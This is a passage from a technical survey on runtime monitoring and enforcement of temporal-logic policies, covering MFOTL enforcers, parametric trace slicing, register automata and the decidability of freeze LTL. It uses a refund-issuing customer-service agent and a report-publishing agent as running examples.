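By default, MonPoly also adds a last position with the largest possible timestamp when it reaches the end of a file, so all open deadlines expire. If a file stops ten minutes after a complaint, the monitor reports a missed two-hour deadline, even though the handover may be recorded at the start of the next file.

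### From detecting violations to preventing them

At position 4 of the example, the monitor reports a refund of 60 euros that the company has already paid. Preventing the payment requires an enforcer, a program that sits between the agent and the refund tool, holds each call until it has been checked, and refuses any call that would be a violation. Past-time rules suit enforcers well because their verdict is available when the call is made.

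An enforcer's guarantees depend on which events it controls. Hublet, Basin and Krstić (2022), in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, consider enforcers that can suppress some events and cause others. For a large class of MFOTL safety policies, they prove that a policy is enforceable exactly when it is equivalent to one in a simpler, syntactically defined fragment. A program can check whether a policy is in this fragment, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two first-order temporal formulas are equivalent. Someone may therefore have to rewrite some enforceable policies into the fragment by hand.

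The refund rule is enforceable if the enforcer can suppress refunds. If it cannot suppress them but can cause approvals, it can still make the formula true by issuing an approval of the right amount whenever the agent pays a refund. This defeats the rule's purpose, so the company should not put `approve` on the list of events the enforcer may cause.

A rule that no customer complains twice in one day is easy to monitor but impossible to enforce, because the company can neither suppress a complaint nor undo it. A rule that a human takes over within two hours of a complaint is enforceable if the enforcer can cause a handover. But the enforcer has to act before the deadline, and if it only responds to events, it might not get the chance. Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, give an enforceable fragment of MFOTL and an algorithm for enforcers that can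 also act without a triggering event. Such an enforcer can issue a command at each tick of a clock, so it can order the handover just before the two hours are over.

Their later tool EnfGuard (*Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, 2025) adds functions, sums and other aggregations, and named subformulas. They evaluated it on six benchmarks with real and synthetic policies and logs.

Enforcement demands more of the connection to the system than monitoring does. In *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, Hublet, Basin and colleagues say developers must ensure that the system reports its concrete actions as the right abstract events and carries out the enforcer's changes. For the customer-service agent, suppressing `refund(52, 60)` could mean that the tool returns an error. If the agent has already told the customer that the money is on its way, the company has made a false promise even though the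 enforcer upheld the refund rule.

### Changing the policy while the monitor runs

When a policy changes, a monitor that has deleted old data may be unable to check the new policy. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider, 2026) studies when a running monitor can switch policies using only what it has stored. Treelike monitors, which include MonPoly and most other practical tools, keep a separate memory for each subformula.

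In the main example, an authority must notify users within 30 days of processing their data, and a new law shortens this to 15 days. For any processing not yet reported, the monitor has to track how much time has passed, up to 30 days. This is enough to check the shorter deadline, so the monitor can always switch to it.

The opposite change, from 15 to 30 days, can fail. Under the old rule, notifications still missing 16 and 20 days after the processing are both overdue, so a monitor that stores only what it needs may record them as the same case. Under the new rule, the first has 14 days left and the second has 10, but the stored record may not distinguish them. In general, a switch is possible exactly when any two histories that the old monitor may treat as the same also lead to the same verdicts under the new policy.

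The refund rule behaves the same way. Shortening the window from 24 to 12 hours requires only the ages in the table. If the window is extended to 48 hours, the monitor lacks approvals that were more than 24 hours old at the change. It may wrongly report refunds that rely on them, but it does not miss any violation. These false reports stop after 24 hours, because the new window then covers only approvals that were in the table at the change or arrived later. If the old log still exists, the company can also restart the monitor from that log.

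For past-time policies without data values, Hublet and colleagues also determine how hard it is to decide whether a switch is always possible. The problem is PSPACE-complete for LTL with past operators. With time bounds, it is EXPSPACE-complete if time advances in whole steps, and for real-valued time the complexity exceeds every fixed tower of exponentials. For first-order policies, they point to an algorithm by Yuan that correctly performs some, but not all, of the possible changes in MonPoly.

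## One monitor for each object

MFOTL formulas use variables to refer to objects. A simpler approach is to write a propositional property without these variables, as if the system had only one order or one pair of related objects. The software then runs a separate copy of the monitor for each order or pair in the log.

Suppose an agent copies data from database tables into reports. It must not publish a report if one of the report's source tables has changed since the agent copied from it. The log has three kinds of events: `snapshot(table, report)` when the agent copies data from the table into the report, `update(table)` when someone changes the table, and `publish(report)` when the agent publishes the report.

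For one table and one report, an automaton with three states can check this rule:

- It starts in the state *unlinked*, because the report contains no data from the table yet.
- A `snapshot` leads from any state to *current*.
- An `update` leads from *current* to *outdated*.
- A `publish` in the state *outdated* is a violation.

All other events leave the state unchanged. LTL can express the same property as `G(publish → ¬(¬snapshot S (update ∧ O snapshot)))`.

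When there are several tables and reports, a single copy of this automaton gives false alarms, because an update to one table makes every report look outdated. Each pair of table and report should therefore have its own copy, which reads only the events that concern that pair.

### Bindings and trace slices

*Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (Roşu and Chen, 2011) defines which events belong to which copy. The property has a set of parameters, here t for the table and r for the report. A binding θ gives values to some, all or none of the parameters, and ⊥ is the binding that gives no values. A parametric event e⟨θ⟩ consists of an event name and a binding. For example, `update(sales)` has the name `update` and the binding t = sales.

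- Two bindings are compatible if they agree on every parameter to which both give a value.
- The join θ ⊔ θ′ of two compatible bindings combines their values. The join of t = sales and r = r1 is the pair (sales, r1).
- θ is less informative than θ′, written θ ⊑ θ′, if θ′ contains all the values in θ. This includes the case where the two are equal.

The trace slice τ↾θ is the part of the trace τ that concerns θ. For an empty trace ε the slice is empty, and each further event either extends it or leaves it unchanged:

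(τ e⟨θ′⟩)↾θ = (τ↾θ) e if θ′ ⊑ θ, and τ↾θ otherwise.

The slice contains only event names, so an ordinary propositional monitor can check it. If P is the property for one table and one report, Roşu and Chen write Λt,r. P for the parametric version. On a trace τ, the parametric version gives a separate verdict for each binding θ, which is P's verdict on τ↾θ, so Λ is not quite "for all". P can also describe a forbidden pattern, and then a match for any binding is a violation.

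The table below shows a trace with two tables, `sales` and `stock`, and two reports, r1 and r2. Report r1 uses both tables and r2 uses only `stock`. Each column on the right gives the state for one pair after each event in that pair's slice, and a dash for all other events.

| Position | Event | (sales, r1) | (stock, r1) | (stock, r2) | (sales, r2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | update(sales) | unlinked | – | – | unlinked |
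| 1 | snapshot(sales, r1) | current | – | – | – |
| 2 | snapshot(stock, r1) | – | current | – | – |
| 3 | snapshot(stock, r2) | – | – | current | – |
| 4 | update(sales) | outdated | – | – | unlinked |
| 5 | publish(r2) | – | – | current | unlinked |
| 6 | publish(r1) | violation | current | – | – |

The slice for (sales, r1) is `update snapshot update publish`, and its last event is a violation. The slice for (stock, r1) is `snapshot publish`, which is legal, so the output also shows which table made r1 outdated. A single monitor that ignored the parameters would also have reported the publication of r2 at position 5.

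The pair (sales, r2) has a slice although r2 contains nothing from `sales`. The property must accept such slices, and it does because its automaton leaves the state *unlinked* only on a snapshot. The simpler formula `G(publish → (¬update S snapshot))` would require a snapshot of every table before any publication and give a false alarm for this pair.

Slicing works for any kind of property of a single object. Roşu and Chen give a context-free grammar for the rule that each function must release a lock as many times as it acquires it. In another example, each copy of the monitor keeps two counters and reports how often one kind of action succeeds. The request-response rule for vending machines can likewise run once per machine, with one integer each.

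Running one monitor for each object requires correct identifiers in the events. Logs of tool calls usually contain them, but in a video of pedestrians, a tracker has to assign them first.

### The monitoring algorithm

A monitor does not know in advance which tables and reports will appear. Roşu and Chen's basic algorithm stores the state of one copy for each binding it has needed so far, and starts with a single copy for ⊥. When an event e⟨θ⟩ arrives, the algorithm

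1. looks up all stored bindings that are compatible with θ,
2. joins each of them with θ,
3. starts a copy for every join that has none yet, using the state of the most informative stored binding below it,
4. advances the copies for all these joins by e and reports any violation.

Practical tools also discard copies whose objects no longer exist.

On the trace above, the algorithm does the following:

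| Position | Event | New copies and their starting points | Existing copies it advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | update(sales) | sales from ⊥ | none |
| 1 | snapshot(sales, r1) | (sales, r1) from sales | none |
| 2 | snapshot(stock, r1) | (stock, r1) from ⊥ | none |
| 3 | snapshot(stock, r2) | (stock, r2) from ⊥ | none |
| 4 | update(sales) | none | sales, (sales, r1) |
| 5 | publish(r2) | r2 from ⊥, (sales, r2) from sales | (stock, r2) |
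| 6 | publish(r1) | r1 from ⊥ | (sales, r1), (stock, r1) |

At position 5, the binding r = r2 is compatible with ⊥, `sales` and (stock, r2). Joining it with each gives r2 alone, (sales, r2) and (stock, r2), and the first two need new copies. The copy for (sales, r2) starts from the copy for `sales`, which has already read both updates. A copy started from ⊥ would have missed them.

Missing earlier updates would do no harm here, but other properties depend on earlier events. In one of Roşu and Chen's examples, a client may use a resource only after both have authenticated. The events are `auth-client(c)`, `auth-resource(r)` and `use(r, c)`, and only the last names both objects. By then, the copy for the pair must already have processed both authentications. When `auth-resource(r)` arrives after `auth-client(c)`, the algorithm creates a copy for the pair, starting from the state of the copy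 for c, so neither event is lost. JavaMOP, a monitoring tool for Java, originally required the first event of every slice to name all the objects, so it could not monitor this property.

Step 3 also requires a single most informative binding. If the algorithm stored only c and r, the pair (r, c) would have two candidates, each with half of the history. Storing every join prevents this.

### Where the cost lies

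Advancing one copy takes little computation, but there can be very many copies. Suppose a company has 1,000 tables and 1,000 reports, each report uses one table, and the log contains an update of every table and a publication of every report. The basic algorithm then keeps a copy for each of the million pairs, although snapshots link only 1,000 of them. Each further update advances about 1,000 copies. Roşu and Chen mention tables with billions of entries in real applications.

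The basic algorithm also searches all stored bindings at every event. A faster version keeps an index that lists the more informative stored bindings for each binding. If the event's binding is already known, the algorithm only has to advance that binding's copy of the monitor and the copies for the bindings in its list.

Later algorithms avoid starting useless copies. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (Shen, Yaseen and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them in PyMOP, a tool for Python. One lets whoever writes a property name a creation event, and starts copies only when that event occurs. With `snapshot` as the creation event, the example needs three copies instead of the basic algorithm's eight. But `use` would be a bad creation event for the authentication rule, because the copy would start too late. The most complex algorithm,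 which JavaMOP also uses, analyses the property beforehand. For each event, it determines which parameters must already have values if a violation is still to be possible, and it skips copies that cannot reach a violation.

Copies can also become useless later. Once a program has deleted report r1, nobody can publish it, so the monitor can discard the copies for r1. If the program has deleted a table, the monitor can discard a copy whose state is *current*, because no further update can occur, but it must keep a copy whose state is *outdated*, because the agent may still publish the report. PyMOP checks for such cases whenever a copy receives an event. *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* (2017) explores identifying unreachable objects by analysing the program in advance.

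These methods rely on the programming language to report when an object has disappeared from memory. An order in a company's database doesn't disappear in this way, so the log would need an event such as `close(order)`, or the monitor would need a time limit after which it may stop tracking an order.

Shen and colleagues used the algorithms to monitor the tests of 1,463 Python projects against 73 properties at once. With the most complex algorithm, tests took on average 12.33 times as long as without monitoring, and 5.78 times as long in the median project. With the basic algorithm, they took on average 33.96 times as long. Projects had on average 12,342 relevant events and 3,845 monitor copies. Only the most complex algorithm finished in all projects. The others sometimes exceeded four hours or 15 gigabytes of memory, often because they had created too many copies. In 849 projects, though,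 the algorithms' times were within two seconds of each other.

### What slicing cannot express

A slice contains no data values, so the base property cannot compare them. It can check that a refund follows an approval for the same order, but not that the approval covers the amount refunded.

The copies also do not communicate. Each can count the refunds on its own order, but none can determine whether more than ten reports are outdated at once. *Accelerated Runtime Verification of LTL Specifications with Counting Semantics* (2014) criticises parametric monitoring for having no formal treatment of "there exists" or of limits on how many objects satisfy a property.

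The lack of "there exists" matters even in simple cases. Suppose every refund needs approval from some manager, and the events are `approve(order, manager)` and `refund(order)`. Ann approves order 17, Ben approves order 52, and the agent pays a refund on order 17. The slice for (17, Ann) is `approve refund`, but the slice for (17, Ben) contains only `refund`, which looks like a violation. Removing the manager from the event solves the problem here, but a rule that also mentions managers elsewhere may need the name. Roşu and Chen allow Λ only at the front of a property. Their method has to work with every specification language, so it cannot rely on a particular syntax, as placing Λ inside a formula would require. They add that nested parameters are harder to understand and slower to monitor.

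Howard Barringer, Ylies Falcone, Klaus Havelund, Giles Reger and David Rydeheard introduced quantified event automata in 2012 to remove some of these limits. Each automaton starts with a list of quantifiers, which can mix "for all" and "there exists". The approval rule becomes ∀order ∃manager, followed by an automaton for one order-manager pair, and Ann's slice alone satisfies it for order 17. The automaton can also store values in variables, somewhat like a register automaton, and its transitions can have conditions. To compare amounts, the copy for each order can store the highest approved amount in a variable b and report any refund above b.

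Variables also let these automata compute totals. *Symbolic Monitoring against Specifications Parametric in Time and Data* (2019) compares MarQ, a tool that monitors them, with MFOTL. Both can express a monthly withdrawal limit, MFOTL with its operators for sums and MarQ with variables.

The quantifiers still have to come first, which restricts their meaning. Suppose managers can revoke their approvals, and the log for order 17 is

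approve(17, Ann), refund(17), revoke(17, Ann), approve(17, Ben), refund(17).

Both refunds had a valid approval. With ∀order ∃manager at the front, however, one manager has to justify both. Ann's approval no longer covers the second refund, and Ben's came too late for the first, so the automaton rejects the log. MFOTL can place the quantifier inside the temporal operator:

`G ∀o (refund(o) → ∃m (¬revoke(o, m) S approve(o, m)))`

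This formula chooses a manager separately for each refund and accepts the log.

### Slicing or MFOTL

Both approaches can express the rule about reports. In MFOTL it is

`G ∀t ∀r (publish(r) → ¬(¬snapshot(t, r) S (update(t) ∧ O snapshot(t, r))))`

For other requirements, one of the two is clearly better. The refund rule with its 24-hour limit suits MFOTL. Suppose a manager approves 90 euros on an order at hour 0 and 40 euros at hour 20. At hour 22 the agent may refund 60 euros, but at hour 26 it may refund at most 40. The monitor has to store both approvals with their ages, which MFOTL's tables already do. Plain slicing cannot compare the amounts, and a quantified event automaton that stores only the highest amount would discard the approval of 40 euros.

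The test-mode rule forbids real refunds after an odd number of toggles. If each agent has its own test mode and the events name the agent, slicing can monitor this rule by running a copy of the one-bit automaton for each agent. Plain MFOTL cannot express the rule. On a log with one agent and one event per hour, quantifiers and time bounds do not help to distinguish an odd number of toggles from an even one, so MFOTL fails for the same reason as LTL. VeriMon's recursive definitions could express the rule.

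### Bugs and false alarms in Java and Python

Most of the evidence on whether such monitors are useful comes from ordinary software. JavaMOP turns a specification into monitoring code that works with any Java program. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) gives an example rule for iterators, objects that go through a collection one element at a time. The rule is that a program must check that another element exists before fetching it, and JavaMOP runs a separate copy of the rule for each iterator.

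Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues (2016), in *How Good are the Specs?*, tested how many bugs such rules find. They monitored 182 rules that researchers had written by hand and 17 that a program had inferred from traces while running the tests of 200 open-source projects. All the rules were about the correct use of Java's standard library. With monitoring, the tests took less than 4.3 times as long on average.

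| | Hand-written rules | Inferred rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 182 | 17 |
| Violations inspected | 652 | 200 |
| False alarms among them | 82.81% | 97.89% |

A false alarm here means that the program broke the rule but had no bug. The researchers reported 95 bugs to the projects' developers, who had accepted or fixed 74 of them by the time of the paper. Under one rule, a thread must lock a collection that several threads share before going through its elements. Checking this rule exposed a bug in TestNG, a widely used testing framework, and the developers accepted the correction.

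A longer version of the study, *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs* by Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues, suggests that the overall false-alarm rate is higher. The 82.81% rate covers only 652 of the 5,263 violations. The other 4,611 all came from 21 rules that were broken, unable to find bugs or certain to give false alarms, so including them would raise the rate. Only 11 of the 182 hand-written rules found any bug, and even those 11 had a false-alarm rate of 45.51%. Inspecting violations and reporting bugs took about 1,200 hours.

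They then left out the 21 bad rules and repeated the experiment on 18 larger projects. Of the 742 violations, 85.95% were false alarms. Removing the worst rules was not enough, although the new projects also differed from the old ones in size and test coverage.

PyMOP's results look better. Shen and colleagues inspected 240 distinct violations and classified 121 as bugs and 103 (42.9%) as false alarms. The other 16 were too difficult to classify. The researchers reported 93 of the bugs, and developers confirmed or fixed 44 and rejected 12. However, the 240 were selected from several thousand violations, so the false-alarm rate may differ for the rest.

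The two studies also counted different things as bugs. Of the 44 reports that developers accepted, 17 were about searching a list where a faster data structure was available, and seven were about random number generators without a fixed starting value. Such problems can be worth fixing, but they provide little evidence about the value of rules that connect several objects. Only 12 of PyMOP's 73 rules involve more than one type of object.

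Shen and colleagues trace all 103 false alarms to three causes. Some rules did not apply to a legitimate use, such as a program that does not need reproducible random numbers. Some were too strict because the people who wrote them lacked knowledge of the field. In other cases the monitor missed relevant events, such as a library's access to a file. The slicing algorithm caused none of the false alarms. The rule about reports could also raise false alarms, because it would count a report as outdated after an update to a column that the report never used.

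## Registers, the freeze quantifier and what can be decided

MFOTL monitors and trace slicing check rules about data values on an existing log. Before a company deploys such rules, it may want to know whether they contradict one another, or whether a new policy forbids everything the old one forbade. Both are questions of satisfiability, since one rule implies another when no trace satisfies the first and violates the second. For LTL, an algorithm can always answer them. When formulas compare values from an infinite set, there is often no such algorithm, and adding one register or one past operator to a logic can make a decidable problem undecidable.

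### Data words and register automata

A data word is a trace in which each event has a label from a finite set, such as `pay`, and a value from an infinite set, such as a transaction number. In *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata*, Demri and Lazić allow only equality tests between values, so the only relevant fact about the values is which positions share one. Comparisons between amounts and deadlines cannot be expressed, and an event with two values, such as `refund(17, 40)`, would have to occupy two positions. But if satisfiability is undecidable even in this setting, it is also undecidable for any richer logic that can express the same properties, including MFOTL.

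In 1994, Michael Kaminski and Nissim Francez introduced register automata, which are finite automata with a fixed number of registers. At each event, a register automaton can compare the event's value with the values in its registers, store the value in one of them, and change state. A nondeterministic one may have several possible moves, and it accepts a trace if some sequence of moves ends in an accepting state.

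One register is enough to recognise the traces in which two payments share a transaction number. The automaton guesses which payment is the first of the two, stores its number and waits for the second. However, no nondeterministic register automaton recognises the traces in which all payments have different numbers. Suppose one with k registers did, and let it read k + 2 payments with different numbers. After the first k + 1, its registers hold at most k numbers, so at least one number it has read, say 71, is in no register. The last number, say 99, is in no register either, because the automaton has not read it yet. The automaton cannot distinguish 71 from 99 at the last step, so it also accepts the trace in which the last payment reuses 71.

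Nondeterministic register automata are not closed under complement, which limits their use for policies. Suppose a company writes each of its rules as such an automaton. It can check the rules for contradictions, because the intersection of two of these automata is also a register automaton, and whether an automaton accepts any trace is decidable (the problem is PSPACE-complete). It cannot check in general whether one rule implies another, because even whether an automaton accepts every data word is undecidable. Kaminski and Francez found that implication can be checked when the implied rule needs only one register.

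*Scoped MSO, Register Automata, and Expressions* (Piórkowski, 2026) gives these automata an equivalent logic and an equivalent form of regular expressions, both of which finite automata have had for decades. Satisfiability for the logic is decidable when formulas compare values by equality or by a dense order, such as the order on the fractions. Because the automata are not closed under complement, the logic has to restrict how formulas compare values. Piórkowski leaves open whether satisfiability would still be decidable for any stronger version.

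### LTL with the freeze quantifier

Freeze LTL adds two symbols to LTL. The formula `↓φ` stores the value of the current event in a register and then evaluates φ at the same position. The formula `↑` holds at a position whose value equals the stored one. With several registers, both symbols carry an index.

The rule that no two payments share a transaction number becomes

`G(pay → ↓ ¬XF(pay ∧ ↑))`

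and the rule that every opened ticket is later closed becomes

`G(open → ↓ F(close ∧ ↑))`

The second formula is false on the trace `open(5)`, `open(8)`, `close(8)` because the register holds 5 at position 0 and no later `close` has this value. The plain LTL formula `G(open → F close)` is true on the same trace.

Demri and Lazić translate every freeze LTL formula into an alternating register automaton. Such an automaton can split into several copies, each with its own registers, and accept only if all copies do. For the payment rule, a new copy starts at every payment and checks whether that payment's number appears again. Each copy needs only one register, but there can be any number of copies, so the logic can express a rule that no nondeterministic register automaton can.

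### Tickets as a counter

The proofs of undecidability again describe the runs of two-counter machines, the simple programs for which no algorithm can decide halting. Here the value of a counter is the number of open tickets. An increment opens a ticket with a new number, a decrement closes one, and a zero test is correct only when no ticket is open. The trace must obey four rules for each counter:

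- no two increments have the same number;
- no two decrements have the same number;
- if an increment comes before a zero test, a decrement with the same number comes between them;
- every decrement has an earlier increment with the same number.

One register is enough for all of them. The rule about zero tests, for example, is

`G(inc → ↓ ¬(¬(dec ∧ ↑) U zero))`

where the part after the register symbol says that no zero test occurs before the matching decrement. The rule about earlier increments looks backwards:

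`G(dec → ↓ O(inc ∧ ↑))`

As in the proof for counting logics, ordinary LTL formulas specify the order of the instructions, and the conjunction of all the formulas is satisfiable exactly when the program halts. Satisfiability is therefore undecidable even with one register and the past operator O.

With two registers, formulas can describe the same programs without looking back, but the proof needs a different encoding. Before every instruction, the trace contains two markers for each counter, `hi` and `lo`, each with a value. An increment gives `hi` a value it has never had before, so `hi` runs through a sequence A, B, C and so on. A decrement moves `lo` one place along the same sequence. The counter's value is the number of places from `lo` to `hi` in that sequence.

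| Next instruction | `hi` | `lo` | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| increment | A | A | 0 |
| increment | B | A | 1 |
| decrement | C | A | 2 |
| decrement | C | B | 1 |
| zero test | C | C | 0 |

A zero test requires the two markers to have the same value, and a decrement requires them to differ. Making `lo` go through the same values as `hi` in the same order is harder. When `hi` changes from A to B, the formula stores A in one register and B in the other. It then requires that whenever `lo` has the value A and the program decrements the counter, the next `lo` has the value B. The formula needs two registers because it has to remember both a value and its successor.

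### Counters that rise by mistake

With one register and only forward-looking operators, formulas cannot require each decrement to use the number of an earlier increment, so a trace may contain an unmatched decrement. The program then continues as if the counter had fallen, although the number of open tickets has not changed. The effect is the same as if the counter had wrongly risen by one just before the decrement.

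Conversely, Demri and Lazić turn each formula of this kind into a counter machine whose counters may rise by mistake at any time. The machine counts how many ticket numbers have copies of the automaton in a given set of states, for instance how many tickets still need a `close`, but it does not store the numbers themselves. A mistaken increase adds a nonexistent ticket that the machine must also close, so errors never cause it to accept a trace that it should reject.

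Satisfiability on finite traces is decidable because such errors make long runs unnecessary. If a run reaches the same program line twice and every counter is at least as high the second time, the steps in between can be skipped, since the counters could have risen by mistake at the first visit. A search for an accepting run can therefore ignore runs with such a repetition. Dickson's lemma implies that every infinite run contains one, so every path of the search ends. The search also has only finitely many continuations to try at each step, because the only errors it has to include are decrements that leave a counter unchanged.

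Satisfiability for one register with "next" and "eventually" is decidable on finite traces but not primitive recursive, so no tower of exponentials bounds the running time, even one as high as the formula is long. This is worse than "nonelementary" alone implies, since a nonelementary problem might still have such a bound.

On infinite traces, the same fragment is undecidable. A formula can require infinitely many simulations of a given program, each with a larger budget of steps and memory. Errors only add to the budget, and a simulation ends only when its budget reaches zero, which requires the simulation to be error-free. An infinite trace of such simulations exists exactly when the program never halts.

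### Logic with two variables

First-order logic can also describe data words, with variables for positions and the relation x ~ y for "x and y have the same value". With three variables satisfiability is undecidable, but with two it is decidable. Two variables are enough for both example rules:

`∀x ∀y (pay(x) ∧ pay(y) ∧ x ~ y → x = y)`

`∀x (open(x) → ∃y (x < y ∧ close(y) ∧ x ~ y))`

Demri and Lazić prove that this logic is equivalent to a fragment of one-register freeze LTL with past operators, in which each temporal operator comes directly after a `↓`. Each `↓` overwrites the register, so a formula can compare only the values at the two ends of a temporal step.

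Two-variable logic can look backwards, so it can require an earlier increment for every decrement. It is still decidable because it cannot express a different condition needed to encode a counter machine. Guha and Rishal (2026), in *Set Automata and Limits of Decidability of Two-Variable Logic on Data Words*, show this with two properties. The first pairs every increment with exactly one later decrement. The second forbids a zero test between an increment and the decrement with the same value, which is a condition on three positions. Two-variable logic can express only the first, and forward-looking freeze LTL with one register can express only the second. A logic that could express both for two counters would be undecidable.

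Without zero tests, the counters form a vector addition system, also known as a Petri net. *μ-calculus on data words* (2014) notes that the automata for two-variable logic reduce to the reachability problem for such systems, on both finite and infinite traces. That problem is decidable, but in 2021 Wojciech Czerwiński and Łukasz Orlikowski, and independently Jérôme Leroux, proved that it is not primitive recursive. Reachability also reduces in polynomial time to satisfiability for two-variable logic, so satisfiability is not primitive recursive either.

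Satisfiability is easier to decide for weaker versions of the logic. If formulas cannot refer to the next position, it is NEXPTIME-complete, according to *Extending Büchi Automata with Constraints on Data Values* (2010), but the logic then cannot express every regular property of the labels. *Reasoning about Data Repetitions with Counter Systems* (2016) gives a forward-looking fragment whose satisfiability can be decided in at most triple-exponential space.

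Guha and Rishal also determine how far one can extend two-variable logic while keeping satisfiability decidable. They add tests on the stretch of trace between two positions with the same value, using a finite algebraic structure called a monoid to recognise the allowed stretches. Satisfiability remains decidable exactly when combining any element of the monoid with itself gives that element back and the monoid's two-sided ideals form a chain under inclusion.

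By the theorem, satisfiability remains decidable with the rule "no audit while a ticket is open", because one audit event only adds a zero test for one group of tickets. If two departments each have their own tickets and their own audits, the logic can describe a two-counter machine, so satisfiability is undecidable. It becomes decidable again if the second department's audit also covers the first department's tickets, because the ideals then form a chain. Testing whether the number of audits between two events is even violates the theorem's other condition, because two audits do not have the same effect as one.

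### Monodic formulas and LTL modulo theories

First-order temporal logic, which is MFOTL without the time bounds, also has a decidable part. Ian Hodkinson, Frank Wolter and Michael Zakharyaschev introduced the monodic fragment in 2000. In a monodic formula, the part under each temporal operator has at most one free variable. The formula `G ∀o (refund(o) → O approve(o))` is monodic, but the version with managers who can revoke their approvals is not, because `¬revoke(o, m) S approve(o, m)` has two free variables. Satisfiability for monodic formulas is decidable if the non-temporal parts also come from a suitable decidable fragment, such as one in which every predicate has a single argument.

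The monodic fragment is decidable even though all four ticket rules for counters have monodic versions. It does not include equality, and without equality no formula can require that exactly one ticket opens at a step. If a trace satisfies a formula, adding a twin of one of its tickets, a second ticket that opens and closes at the same moments, leaves the formula satisfied. The number of open tickets therefore cannot serve as a counter that changes by exactly one. Adding equality makes the fragment undecidable. If a solver finds a contradiction in the fragment, the contradiction still holds for logs with one event per step, because that restriction only removes traces.

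LTL modulo theories replaces propositions with constraints on numbers or other data. Felli, Montali and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces*, use the example of an online auction with variables for the price p, the last bidder b and the remaining time t. A prime marks a variable's value at the next step. The formula

`F(b′ = u ∧ t ≤ ε ∧ p′ ≥ 1.2·p)`

detects that user u raised the price by at least 20% when the last bid was a while ago, which can be a sign that the user is driving up the price for the seller. A formula can also require x′ = x + 1, so a single variable can serve as a counter. Satisfiability is therefore undecidable even if formulas compare only neighbouring steps. It is decidable if they compare only values within one step, and for some classes of formulas with limited comparisons between steps. The list of variables is fixed,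 so the logic has no direct way to speak of an unlimited number of orders.

### The logics side by side

Model checking requires a model that produces the kind of trace the logic describes. For LTL and linear dynamic logic (LDL), the model is a Kripke structure, and for CaRet it is a recursive state machine. For two-variable logic, it can be a Kripke structure in which each event carries an arbitrary value. For freeze LTL, it can be a nondeterministic register automaton. Demri and Lazić's method decides whether all finite traces of such an automaton, with any number of registers, satisfy a forward-looking formula that uses one register.

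| Logic | Satisfiability | Model checking | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | fixed memory |
| LDL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | fixed memory |
| CaRet | exponential time | exponential time | one stack |
| Freeze LTL, one register, no past operators | finite traces: decidable, not primitive recursive; infinite traces: undecidable | same as satisfiability | memory grows with the number of values |
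| Freeze LTL, two registers | undecidable | undecidable | memory grows with the number of pairs of values |
| Two-variable logic | decidable, not primitive recursive | decidable, not primitive recursive | memory grows with the number of values |
| MFOTL | undecidable | undecidable | tables, for guarded formulas with bounded future |

Monitoring here means checking what the log contains so far. For freeze LTL on a finished log of n events, a program can compute the truth value of each subformula at each position for every possible combination of register contents. With r registers there are at most (n + 1)^r combinations, so the time is polynomial in n when r is fixed. Monitoring the payment rule requires memory that grows with the log, since any number that has occurred might occur again.

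As with MFOTL, a monitor that reports violations as soon as they are inevitable has to solve satisfiability problems. For LTL, Bauer and colleagues prove that deciding whether every continuation of a trace violates a formula is PSPACE-complete, as hard as satisfiability. Felli and colleagues show that the problem can be undecidable for richer logics by reducing satisfiability to it. To test whether a formula ψ is satisfiable, they give the monitor the formula `X ψ` and a trace with a single event. `X ψ` is false on this trace because there is no next event. Deciding whether this violation is permanent also decides whether any trace satisfies ψ.

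The ticket rule has no deadline, so no unfinished log can settle it. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, give a simple test for MTL, which has time bounds like MFOTL but no data. A monitor can detect every violation of a formula if each "until" without a time bound is in the scope of an odd number of negations. Written with "until" and "not", `G(open → F close)` is

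`¬(true U (open ∧ ¬(true U close)))`

The inner "until" is under two negations, so the formula fails the test. With a deadline of two hours on `F`, it passes.

### Building a system from a specification

Synthesis requires more than satisfiability, namely a program that meets the specification whatever its environment does. For specifications with registers, decidability depends on the type of automaton. Léo Exibard, Emmanuel Filiot and Pierre-Alain Reynier showed in 2019 that synthesis is decidable for deterministic register automata. It is undecidable for nondeterministic automata and for universal ones, which accept an input only if all their runs accept it.

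The payment rule requires a universal automaton because every payment starts its own check. Ayrat Khalimov, Benedikt Maderbacher and Roderick Bloem showed in 2018 that synthesis from universal automata becomes decidable once the number of registers in the program to be built is fixed. If no program with three registers exists, one with four might still work. The search does not cover programs that keep their data in an ordinary database.

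### What a company loses

No tool can find every contradiction between MFOTL rules before deployment. An undetected contradiction may appear only months later, when a rare combination of events makes a violation unavoidable. The company also loses the general test of whether a new policy implies the old one, which it had for permission rules written as visibly pushdown automata.

Undecidable problems differ in what a partial method can achieve. For two-register freeze LTL on finite traces, a program can try all traces in order of length, up to renaming of values. It eventually finds a satisfying trace if the rules are consistent, but may run forever if they are contradictory. For one-register freeze LTL on infinite traces, a procedure can eventually confirm every contradiction but may run forever on consistent rules. Full first-order temporal logic lacks even a procedure that confirms every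 contradiction because, as Ferreira and colleagues note, no program can list all valid formulas.

A common substitute is to limit the number of objects. With three orders and two managers, every quantifier becomes a finite conjunction or disjunction, and rules without arithmetic become ordinary LTL. A trace that satisfies the new policy and violates the old one disproves the claim that the new policy is at least as strict, but failing to find such a trace does not prove the claim in general. For example, a rule that payments never stop is consistent with a rule that no two payments share a transaction number, but the two appear contradictory with any finite set of numbers.

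The company can also run the monitors for both policies on its old logs and look at each case where only one reports a violation. This requires no satisfiability check, but it covers only situations that have already occurred.

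## Scenes with many objects in space

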